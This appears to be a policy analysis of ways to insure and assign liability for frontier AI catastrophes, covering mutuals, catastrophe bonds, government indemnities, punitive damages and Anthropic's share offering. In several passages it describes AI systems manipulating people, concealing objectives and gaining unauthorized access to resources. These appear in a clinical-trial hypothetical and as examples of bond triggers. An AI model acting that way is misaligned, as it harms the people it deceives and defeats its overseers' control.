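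Without the ban on pure captives, the richest developers would insure themselves, and Trout fears that the rest could not find cover. Trout also wants the insurer to have a high financial rating, such as an A from A.M. Best. A captive sells nothing to the public, so its parent can ignore a downgrade. But a rating rule would not be enough without the ban, since BP's captive had a high rating just before the Deepwater Horizon spill. Lawmakers would also have to deal with fronting, in which a developer buys its policy from an established insurer that passes the whole risk back to the developer's captive. The developer would then obey the law and still bear its own losses.

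At a premium rate of 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which Anthropic earned in just over two days in the first half of 2026. A small developer could not pay that, so Trout suggests that if the law applies to small developers at all, the amount of cover it requires could depend on how active they are.

A mandate would give insurers power over rich developers that they lack today. Anthropic could turn down a voluntary $5 billion policy if it disliked the conditions, but under a mandate it would have to satisfy the insurer or stop the work the law covered. Trout does not want developers to stop for lack of insurance, and calls that outcome a "pyrrhic victory".

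Some legislatures prefer to rely on private auditors. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory insurance would work better. Developers would choose and pay their auditors, it argues, while an insurer puts its own capital at risk. Developers usually choose and pay their insurers too, so the advantage depends on the insurer expecting to pay claims. If catastrophes are rare, a lenient insurer might make money for many years before it had to pay a claim.

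### How the mutual would work

Benjamin Franklin founded the oldest American mutual, the Philadelphia Contributionship, in 1752 to insure houses against fire. Trout and colleagues credit it with encouraging people to build in brick and improving firefighters' equipment. Trout also finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making their customers safer involve mutuals.

In their paper on insuring AI agents, Trout and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best. This definition could be used to decide who may join a developers' mutual. According to Trout, members would pay premiums based on their riskiness and level of activity.

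Trout, Kvist and Dattani want the mutual to enforce safety standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool money for safety research. They complain that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Cyber insurers accept a similar outcome when they let lawyers discourage written reports. A mutual that covered every developer would have more reason to insist on written reports, because it would keep all the savings from accidents they helped prevent.

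The mutual could ask how a developer contains its models during tests, who can copy them, and which test results would stop a release. It could charge more if the answers were poor, or refuse cover until the developer fixed the problem. Trout suggests that members lend the mutual some of their engineers, as nuclear companies have done.

Developers have some reasons to join a mutual voluntarily. They can't buy much catastrophe cover elsewhere, a mutual would be cheaper than a joint underwriting association, and a disaster at one company could damage them all. Trout thinks the government could help simply by signalling that it would not challenge the scheme. But the richest developers can pay for most accidents themselves, and a developer that thinks itself safer than its rivals won't want to share their losses. Like the owners of nuclear plants, developers would probably need a law to get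 them to join.

### The coverage tower

A mutual with a handful of members could not pay for the worst disasters. Trout and colleagues therefore place it in a coverage tower, a stack of policies in which each layer pays once the layers below it have run out. In a tower modelled on nuclear insurance, commercial insurers would pay first, then the developers' mutual, and finally the government. Catastrophe bonds could add some money from investors. Trout and colleagues do not say how large each layer should be, but they think private insurers could, with difficulty, cover losses in the low tens of billions of dollars.

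The government already tends to rescue people after disasters, so Trout and colleagues want it to promise help in advance and ask for something in return. It could require better security or more openness from developers and charge them premiums. It could also share summary scores with the mutual from classified tests that no private insurer could run itself, such as tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

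CSIS also recommends a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. A firm federal promise to pay would go further than the act now does, and might make developers less careful. Trout and colleagues note evidence of moral hazard in the federal terrorism insurance program, which they describe as a straight subsidy.

### Shared residual liability

Under Friedman's plan, no one would have to buy insurance, but if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the others would have to pay the rest. American insurers already have a similar arrangement. When one becomes insolvent, a state guaranty fund pays its customers' claims with money from the others.

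Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests estimating this risk with a formula based on the developer's computing power, model size, and AI revenue, much as the agency that insures American bank deposits does to charge banks. But those inputs mostly measure size, so a developer that improved its security without shrinking would owe as much as before. Cyber premiums based on revenue have the same weakness.

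Friedman hopes that developers would then watch one another, agree on safety practices and share tools for keeping AI under control. At present, a developer that pays for such a tool gets only part of the benefit, because its rivals can copy the tool. If the developer also had to pay for its rivals' accidents, it would want them to use the tool.

One objection is that developers would take more risks if their rivals had to pay part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would pay only after the developer at fault had run out of money, so it would still lose everything it had. It can lose no more than that under the present system, in which victims bear the remaining cost.

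Friedman is not sure that rivals should pay only after the developer at fault goes bankrupt. A failing developer might be close to an important advance in safety, and a less scrupulous company might buy its assets or hire its staff. The law could instead make rivals pay any damages above a fixed sum and treat their payments as a loan to the developer at fault. That would keep the developer in business but weaken the threat of bankruptcy.

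The plan also needs courts to hold the first developer liable, because otherwise its rivals would have nothing to pay. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, deliberately avoids the question of liability. Friedman notes in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter version of the proposal, that the plan could work alongside commercial insurance or changes to liability law. Insurance would raise the amount of damage at which rivals had to start paying.

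### Who would pay for a $30 billion accident

Suppose there are five frontier developers, equally large and risky, and one causes an accident that does $30 billion of damage. These numbers are invented for illustration, except for the $2 billion policy, which is Trout's suggested minimum.

Under Trout's mandate, the developer has a $2 billion policy from a joint underwriting association. In the coverage tower, commercial insurers pay the first $2 billion, the mutual pays the next $18 billion from capital its five members contributed equally, and the government pays the last $10 billion. Under Friedman's plan, nobody has insurance, and rivals pay only after the developer at fault runs out of money. The table shows who pays, in billions of dollars, if that developer can pay only $10 billion and if it can pay everything.

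| Design | What the developer can pay | Developer at fault | Four rivals together | Insurers | Government | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's mandate | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Coverage tower | 10 | 3.6 | 14.4 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Shared residual liability | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trout's mandate | 30 or more | 28 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage tower | 30 or more | 3.6 | 14.4 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
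| Shared residual liability | 30 or more | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trout's mandate gives the insurers, but not rival developers, a reason to inspect the developer. If a mutual had issued the policy instead, each of its five members would have lost $400 million. That is enough to make them care about one another's safety, though most of the damage would still go unpaid if the developer had little money.

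Under the coverage tower, each rival stands to lose $3.6 billion, but the tower also protects the developer at fault the most. A developer that could have paid the full $30 billion loses only $3.6 billion, 88 percent less than without insurance. A large deductible would restore some of its incentive to be careful. Without one, the mutual's inspections would have to offset a great deal of moral hazard.

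Under shared residual liability, developers would have the most reason to watch their poorest rivals, since each would lose $5 billion if a poor developer caused the accident and nothing if a rich one did. An accident caused by a rich developer would cost its rivals money only if the losses were much larger, perhaps above the $75 billion that a company of Anthropic's size might still be able to pay. A loss far beyond that might bankrupt the rivals too.

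Even when rivals have a reason to watch a developer, each may leave the work to the others. Suppose the poor developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing the $30 billion accident, and thorough inspections would halve that chance. The inspections would save its four rivals an expected $100 million a year, or $25 million each. If the inspections cost $40 million a year, no single rival would pay for them, although the four together would gain $60 million. A mutual could charge each of them $10 million and hire the inspectors. Friedman expects developers to form mutuals for protection against the new liability, and sharing the cost of inspections gives them another reason to do so.

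These sums include only damages that courts would award, and the wider cost to the economy could be greater. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks of September 11, 2001, cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which only about $56 billion was for lost lives and property.

### Pricing without claims

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, though an insurer that could not might still require safeguards and charge larger developers more. Trout's review of other disasters suggests that insurers often price rare risks reasonably well when they know they are covering them, but badly when they have not considered them. Life insurers coped with pandemics, but the long lockdowns of 2020 surprised companies that insured businesses against interruptions. Before the September 11 attacks, insurers covered terrorism without paying it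 much attention. After losing $32.5 billion in the attacks, they quickly limited terrorism cover or left the market.

Trout therefore suggests that the law make insurers search systematically for new threats. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, from AI Frontiers, proposes adapting a tool from the federal terrorism insurance program, under which insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. This would help a mutual estimate how much it could lose in a given disaster. The mutual would still have to estimate how likely the disaster was, which is harder.

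A mutual can survive overcharging more easily than other insurers can, because it returns the surplus to its members. But if it can't tell which members are safe and which are reckless, the safe members subsidise the reckless ones and may leave if the law allows it.

### Trade secrets and control by members

Developers guard their training methods, and an engineer on loan from a rival might learn a lot about them during an inspection. Friedman points out that many of the largest American law firms own mutuals together, although they compete hard and could buy commercial insurance. But a law firm's past mistakes are probably less useful to its rivals than the design of a developer's next model. The mutual could use its own permanent staff and give members only summary scores, like those that Trout and colleagues want from the government's classified tests. Incident reviews would be harder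 to handle this way, since members could learn little from them without the details.

The members might also use their control of the mutual to keep its rules weak. In a mutual of five, three members could outvote the other two, and all five might agree to avoid an expensive precaution. Trout describes a related danger under negligence law, where courts judge a company partly by the usual practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry would want to bring the worst companies up to that standard, but would have less reason to raise it, because a higher standard could make its other customers look careless. Strict liability would remove this problem, since a developer would have to pay regardless of how its conduct compared with its rivals'.

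Insurers might also lobby for weaker liability laws. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence of insurers' influence, and adds that courts tend to award higher damages against insured defendants. The study is only weak reassurance about a mutual owned by some of the world's richest companies, because those companies can lobby without the mutual's help.

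### Antitrust law

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of unlawfully agreeing to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed that day. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes further cooperation among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

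A mutual would go further than public statements because its members would agree on rules and penalise anyone who broke them. If one of those rules delayed a new model, subscribers could make the same complaint and use the policy as evidence.

Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. To remove any doubt, Congress could write an exemption into the law that created the scheme. Trout points to the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which already shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law. But the Act does not protect boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. This limit matters most if insurance is compulsory and only the mutual sells it, because a refusal could then shut down a competitor of the mutual's owners. The mutual would need good evidence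 that it refused for safety reasons.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not oppose companies asking Congress or the White House to regulate AI. A scheme imposed by Congress should therefore be easier to defend than one developers agreed among themselves. Trout prefers that developers form a mutual voluntarily, with compulsion as a fallback, but antitrust law gives developers a reason to wait for a mandate. In his essay, Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate, or at least enable, safety talks between companies.

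### Developers outside the scheme

A developer that stayed outside the scheme would avoid its costs and inspections, and could use the savings to compete with its members. An American mandate could reach foreign developers by making insurance a condition of selling in the United States. This condition would not work for a model whose developer had published its weights abroad, since people could use the model without buying anything. Under shared residual liability, the victims of an accident caused by a non-member would get nothing from the members.

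Developers might also move dangerous work to small companies below the threshold for joining, as some firms seem to have done with hazardous jobs. Lawmakers could reduce this by making the developer that ordered the work liable for it. They could also lower the threshold, but that would bring in companies that could not afford a $2 billion policy.

### Whether insurance would displace regulation

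Trout takes seriously the objection that governments might never hire people who understand frontier AI if a mutual seemed to be handling the problem. But Trout thinks private and public oversight can support each other. Companies police themselves more strictly when they fear that the government will step in, and insurers can try out safety measures that governments later require, as happened with airbags.

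The threat of government action is credible only if officials can tell when the mutual is failing, so they would need some expertise of their own. The nuclear insurers could start from a large public regulator's findings, but if an AI mutual did all the inspections itself, the government would depend for information on an insurer owned by the companies being inspected. The classified tests that Trout and colleagues propose would help by giving the government its own evidence about the models.

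### Interest from companies and legislatures

No developer, insurer or legislature appears to have adopted any of the three designs. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali helped write the paper that proposes the coverage tower, but the paper states that authorship does not imply that their employers endorse it or that each author agrees with every claim.

Lawmakers have shown more interest in private auditors. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has created a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five auditing organisations, and that Virginia is studying the idea. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors. A bill failed in California that would have offered protection from lawsuits to developers who met private standards.

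## Proposals to price losses that no insurer can pay

Commercial insurers and a developers' mutual might together pay for an AI catastrophe costing a few tens of billions of dollars. Three proposals deal with larger losses. Daniel Reti and the law professor Gabriel Weil want developers to sponsor catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a defined AI disaster occurs. Trout wants the government to cover the largest losses and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Weil also wants courts to order extra damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe.

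### How a catastrophe bond works

Insurers have used catastrophe bonds since the mid-1990s, mainly against hurricanes and earthquakes. The company that wants protection, called the sponsor, sets up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, which sells bonds to investors and keeps their money in safe assets. The investors receive a regular coupon, made up of the interest on those assets and a spread, which the sponsor pays much as it would pay an insurance premium.

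The contract also defines a trigger, such as a hurricane that costs the sponsor more than a certain amount. If the trigger occurs before the bond matures, the vehicle releases some or all of the cash to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that part of their principal. Otherwise they get all their principal back. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) points out that there is little risk of investors failing to pay, because the vehicle already holds the cash.

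This security is expensive. A bond ties up a dollar of cash for every dollar of cover, whereas American insurers have promised $27 to $41 of cover for each dollar of their surplus. The market is also small compared with the losses that worry AI researchers. In late November 2026, the trade news site Artemis reported $67.6 billion of outstanding catastrophe bonds in *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*, including $22 billion issued that year.

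### What a bond for AI accidents would cost

Investors expect a spread well above the expected loss, which is the share of their money they would lose per year on average. The average spread on new bonds in the second quarter of 2026 was 6.63 percent, or 2.29 times the expected loss, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). The multiple was 4.82 in the same quarter of 2023.

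*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) assumes an expected loss of 2 percent and a spread of 10 to 14 percent, five to seven times the expected loss, because investors ask for more when they understand a risk poorly. (Reti and Weil describe the spread as four to six times the expected loss, but then add the expected loss again.) In their example, five developers each pay $10 million a year. The table shows how much cover that $50 million would buy at different spreads. The last row is a hypothetical case in which investors think the risk is higher.

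| Bond | Expected loss per year | Spread | Cover for $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average new bond, second quarter of 2026 | 2.89% | 6.63% | $754 million |
| AI bond, low estimate | 2% | 10% | $500 million |
| AI bond, high estimate | 2% | 14% | $357 million |
| AI bond, if investors fear more | 5% | 25% | $200 million |

In the second row, investors put $500 million into the vehicle. If its assets earn 4 percent, investors receive $20 million a year from them and another $50 million from the developers. They can expect to lose an average of $10 million a year. The developers therefore pay five times the average loss, and a company that could find $500 million itself would save money by going without the cover.

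The bonds would also cover at most $500 million at first, which is the amount Trout expects specialist insurers to offer and far less than the losses the bonds are meant for. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, still well below Trout's $20 billion limit for commercial insurance.

The 2 percent figure is a guess. An AI Frontiers article that favours insuring against AI disasters concedes that bond investors, like insurers, estimate risk mainly from past losses, which hardly exist for frontier AI. Reti and Weil reply that a failed sale would be useful information, since it might mean the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also stay away because they couldn't judge the risk at all, or because an AI disaster would hit their technology shares at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that investors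 could protect themselves by betting against those shares, though they would probably want a higher spread to cover the cost.

### Whether bonds would make developers safer

Reti and Weil want part of each developer's coupon to depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score for its safety practices. The index would draw on work by organisations that already test models, such as METR and the UK's AI safety institute. A developer with a bad score would pay more. Developers would also have to publish information about their risks and accept outside audits before investors would buy the bonds. Reti has an interest in this idea because he is chief executive of Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk, according to his AI Frontiers author profile.

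At the proposed scale, the difference in price between the safest and most dangerous developers would be trivial. Each of the five developers would have $100 million of cover. If the safest paid 10 percent and the most dangerous 14 percent, the gap would be $4 million a year, about what Anthropic earned per hour in the first half of 2026. A gap of $400 million would require a $10 billion bond for each developer, or $50 billion in total, which is about three quarters of the current catastrophe bond market.

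No developer would sponsor these bonds without outside pressure. Reti and Weil hope the threat of lawsuits will persuade some, but they also suggest that regulators could make sponsoring a minimum amount a condition of a licence. Congress or a state would first have to create that licence.

Investors might not inspect developers either. A fund with $5 million in an AI bond has little reason to spend $1 million examining a developer's tests, especially if other bondholders would share the benefit. It can instead demand a high spread and diversify into many other bonds. The inspection would then fall to whoever compiled the index. Unlike an insurer, the compiler would not lose money by giving a reckless developer a good score, unless it had to pay compensation for its mistakes or lost customers.

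The existing market gives little evidence that bonds encourage prevention. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, reports that a $600 million bond for North Carolina's property insurers was the first to reward measures taken before a disaster to reduce damage. Several earlier attempts had failed, and the market was by then about thirty years old.

### What would count as an AI disaster

Most catastrophe bonds pay according to the sponsor's own losses. An AI developer's losses would mostly be legal damages, so payment might have to wait for a court ruling, which could take years. A judge found BP grossly negligent four years after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

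A parametric trigger pays out faster because it depends on a measurement, such as wind speed, rather than on anyone's losses. Only about 3 percent of the money raised in the second quarter of 2026 used a parametric trigger alone, according to Artemis. Reti and Weil give the example of an AI system gaining unauthorized access to more than a certain amount of resources. Readers who replied on AI Frontiers asked what it means for an AI to control resources, and what should happen if the money is in the name of a person acting for the AI. They also asked about disasters that involve models from several developers, or a person who uses AI to obtain a biological weapon.

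A simple trigger could release too much money or none. If the trigger were unauthorised access, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might have released the whole $500 million, five times the value of the computing power that Hugging Face requested. The same trigger would release nothing if a chatbot persuaded many people to harm themselves.

A bond could instead pay when AI losses across the whole industry passed a certain total. Nobody would then have to prove which model caused the losses, but a careful developer's bond might pay for a rival's accident. Reti and Weil favour a combination in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court decides whether to release it. Each developer could also write its own trigger, and investors could demand a higher return if the wording was vague. That would avoid the need for a universal definition, but investors would have to read the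 wording closely.

The choice of trigger also affects what developers report. A developer facing large claims wants its bond to pay out, so it has no reason to hide the disaster and may even exaggerate it. But it would gain by hiding small incidents, because they would lower its score on the risk index and raise its coupon.

A market for such bonds has been slow to form. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggested that societal-scale AI incidents might lead to one. Artemis's list of risks for bonds issued in the first half of 2026 includes cyberattacks, terrorism and healthcare costs, but not AI accidents.

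### A government indemnity with fees set by experts

Under Trout's plan, every AI developer would have to join a federal program that promised to pay damages too large for insurers, much as the American government once covered a layer of nuclear losses. Each developer would pay a fee equal to the expected cost of the risks it created.

Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of uninsurable damage. Its fee would be $200 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $100 million a year, so it would be worth buying if it cost less than that. No investor has to put up $2 trillion, and the developer pays the fee whether or not the disaster happens.

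The fee has to fall when a developer becomes more careful, or the program would create the same moral hazard as insurance at a fixed premium. The government therefore needs an estimate of each developer's risk. Since there are no past catastrophes to base it on, Trout would survey experts, including people who work for the developers and know things outsiders don't.

Experts may answer carelessly or dishonestly, so Trout would pay them according to a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert states what they believe and predicts how the other experts will answer. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than people who disagree with it do, so an expert's honest answer is the one most likely to exceed the group's prediction.

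For example, the survey asks whether a model has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The experts predict that 25 percent will say yes, but 40 percent do. A simple version of the score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

yes: ln(40 ÷ 25) = 0.47; no: ln(60 ÷ 75) = −0.22.

Those who said yes earn more. Another score rewards accurate predictions about the others, which discourages people from making false ones to inflate the first.

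The method can reveal what experts believe, but it cannot supply knowledge that none of them has. If honest estimates for the developer above ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, its fee could be anywhere from $2 million to $20 billion. Developers' staff would also have a strong motive to lie. If their answers could lower a $200 million fee by a tenth, their employer would save $20 million a year, far more than any expert could expect to earn from the survey. The method works best with many people who answer independently, but colleagues at a handful of developers could easily agree on what to say.

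A developer could also hide small incidents so that outside experts would not raise their estimates. But a developer with no incidents would still owe the fee if the experts had other evidence that its models were dangerous. The fee also would not depend on a court or a disaster trigger. The problems with courts and triggers would return only when victims claimed compensation and the government had to decide which losses it had promised to pay.

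Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, which developers tend to underfund. The money would follow developers' own contributions, through a formula called Quadratic Financing. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the total. If five developers each give $1 million, the project receives

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $25 million,

of which the public fund pays $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million and nobody else gives anything, the project receives only that $5 million. Research that helps everyone thus gets the largest subsidy. The same feature invites abuse, because five developers could agree to support one another's favourite projects and have the fund pay four fifths of the cost.

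### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would use punitive damages to make a developer pay for the catastrophe it risked but did not cause. Courts would add these to the compensatory damages they usually order, which match the harm the defendant did.

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. A court can award these patients compensation. But the deceit also shows that the system pursued its task in ways its makers did not intend, and a more capable system might have concealed this until it could do far more damage. The company took that risk when it released the system, so Weil wants it to pay for the risk as well as the injuries.

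A formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* sets the punitive damages S for each victim:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>).

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for. C<sub>P</sub> is this victim's loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is all the harm from the system that courts can expect to compensate. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much precautions against this kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10 percent. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

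Suppose N is $2 billion and C<sub>T</sub> is $100 million, half of it from deceit and half from ordinary mistakes. Deceit is closely tied to the catastrophic risk (0.9) and mistakes hardly at all (0.1), for an average of 0.5. A patient who loses $1 million through deceit receives punitive damages of

$2 billion × (1 ÷ 100) × (0.9 ÷ 0.5) = $36 million.

A customer who loses the same amount through a mistake receives $4 million. If all the expected lawsuits succeed, punitive damages total $2 billion, the full expected cost of the catastrophes. A developer that prevents half of the injuries without reducing the risk of catastrophe still owes the same $2 billion in punitive damages, divided among fewer victims.

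However, a developer that prevents or hides every small injury pays no punitive damages. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that developers might eliminate these warnings without doing much about the catastrophe. Weil would therefore give E<sub>P</sub> a lot of weight, so that developers pay most for the injuries they can prevent only by reducing the larger danger. This does not stop developers from hiding injuries. The deceived patients need the system's records to prove what it did, and with $36 million at stake for each patient, the developer's lawyers would have even more reason than cyber lawyers do to discourage a written investigation.

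### Estimating the risk in court

Someone also has to estimate N. Weil suggests testing whether a model can cause particular catastrophes and how likely it is to cause them. The results would give a minimum estimate, since testers will not think of everything. The court would ask what a reasonable developer should have estimated before training or releasing the model, without assuming the developer could have known about the later accident.

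Each side would bring its own experts, and the jury would choose between them. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil argues that juries need not be accurate, because if they guess too high as often as too low, developers will still expect to pay about the right amount. But juries might share a bias, since most jurors have no experience judging tiny probabilities and would hear these cases just after a model had done something alarming.

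American law is a larger obstacle. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Courts are unlikely to change both rules, so Weil looks mainly to legislatures, which could also warn developers before the first accident. A statute would still be subject to constitutional limits on how far punitive damages may exceed compensation. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and the patient in the example would receive 36 times the compensation.

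Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung want liability to play a smaller part, mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability makes developers look for precautions that regulators don't yet know about. But Weil accepts that liability gives developers too little reason to fund research their rivals can use. Trout's research fund would pay for that work. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil was still presenting the punitive damages plan in February 2026 and regularly advises legislators.

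### When nobody is left to pay

No court can order compensation after human extinction or a disaster that destroys the legal system. Even a smaller catastrophe could cause losses greater than everything a developer owns. American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules, so a million deaths would be a $10 trillion loss, nearly seven times Anthropic's market value.

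Catastrophe bonds cannot price extinction. A bondholder who dies with everyone else loses no more by owning the bond than by owning cash, so investors have no reason to demand a higher spread for that risk. The spread would reflect only disasters that investors expected to survive. Reti and Weil think their bonds would still make extinction less likely, which could be true if the same precautions prevent both large and extreme disasters.

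Trout's fees and Weil's punitive damages avoid this problem because developers pay before a catastrophe happens. But punitive damages work only if near misses are common. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion, but it falls to $100 billion with only ten near misses per catastrophe.

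Extinction would far exceed either limit. At $10 million for each of 8 billion people, and nothing for future generations, the loss would be $80 quadrillion. A developer that created a one in a million chance of extinction would owe $80 billion, almost five times Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and would probably delay its model, as Weil thinks it should. If the experts or the jury put the chance at one in a billion, the developer would owe $80 million, less than a day's revenue at Anthropic's rate, and could release the model immediately. They would have no record of past disasters from which to determine which estimate was right.

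## Investors and lenders in Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's shareholders have about $1.5 trillion at risk, compared with perhaps $500 million for buyers of an AI catastrophe bond, and no exclusion or policy limit protects the shareholders. If investors on that scale demanded safety conditions in return for their money, the absence of insurers would matter much less.

Investors had a good opportunity to do so in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Trading began on November 19, and the sale closed the next day with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it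 already had $131 billion on hand. Anthropic can therefore do without new investors for some time.

OpenAI may follow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) describes Anthropic's sale as a benchmark for a possible OpenAI listing.

### What Anthropic had to disclose

American law lets a company sell risky shares, or shares in a dangerous business, as long as it describes both honestly. The company's registration statement must contain the facts a reasonable investor would consider important. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews the disclosure but does not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that no regulator has approved or disapproved of the shares.

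If the statement contains an important falsehood or omission, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. Suppose Anthropic had hidden a serious safety failure, and the discovery cut its share price from $83 to $60. Buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $26 billion in total. This liability gives a developer a strong reason to disclose dangers, but doesn't require it to reduce them. The company would also pay the damages from its own funds, so one group of shareholders would largely be paying another. People injured by the model would have to sue separately.

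Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that the risk section takes up about 30 percent of the filing but covers harm to outsiders only where it might cost Anthropic money. Chakravorti wants a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", that would explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Delaware law already requires Anthropic to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, but Chakravorti thinks those reports describe effort rather than results.

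Anthropic also warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Lawyers who discourage written reports after a cyberattack have the same worry. This worry gives a company reason to warn broadly that models may conceal their objectives, for example, rather than report how often a model has done so.

Some of the warnings concern safety decisions that could reduce Anthropic's sales. The company may delay or withhold a model, and it has already lost government business by refusing to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects the dispute might make other customers delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. These warnings give Anthropic some freedom to put safety first, since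 investors who read them can't easily claim that a delay surprised them. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

### What shareholders can do

Shareholders who think a company is taking too many risks can usually vote against its directors or propose a resolution. Neither is likely to work at Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of the company's five classes of shares was for sale to the public.

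| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None on general matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

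The general vote elects the other three directors and decides shareholder proposals. The founders' company holds 50.1 percent of this vote, and selling more Class A shares would not reduce that percentage. It could therefore defeat a proposal for independent safety tests even if every Class A shareholder voted for it. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the one exception is that the founders' votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote.

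Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent. Their stakes are worth about $420 billion together, but neither company has a general vote. Investors may not gain much power when the founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which companies once used to resist hostile takeovers.

Shareholders can also sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Delaware lets shareholders of a listed company enforce that duty if together they own 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price on November 20, $2 million bought about 22,500 shares, which a pension fund could easily own. Winning would be much harder, because courts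 rarely overturn an informed decision by directors with no personal interest in it. The duty also protects a board that delays a model for safety reasons from investors who wanted it sooner.

Investors' remaining option is to sell their shares. A falling price hurts founders and staff who own shares, but it would barely affect Anthropic's ability to raise money. If a safety scare cut the company's value by a tenth, raising another $20 billion would mean selling about 1.5 percent of the company instead of 1.3 percent.

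### Whether the trust is a safety check

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power than any outside investor. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can elect and remove a majority of the board. If they thought a planned release was reckless, they could elect directors willing to replace the chief executive.

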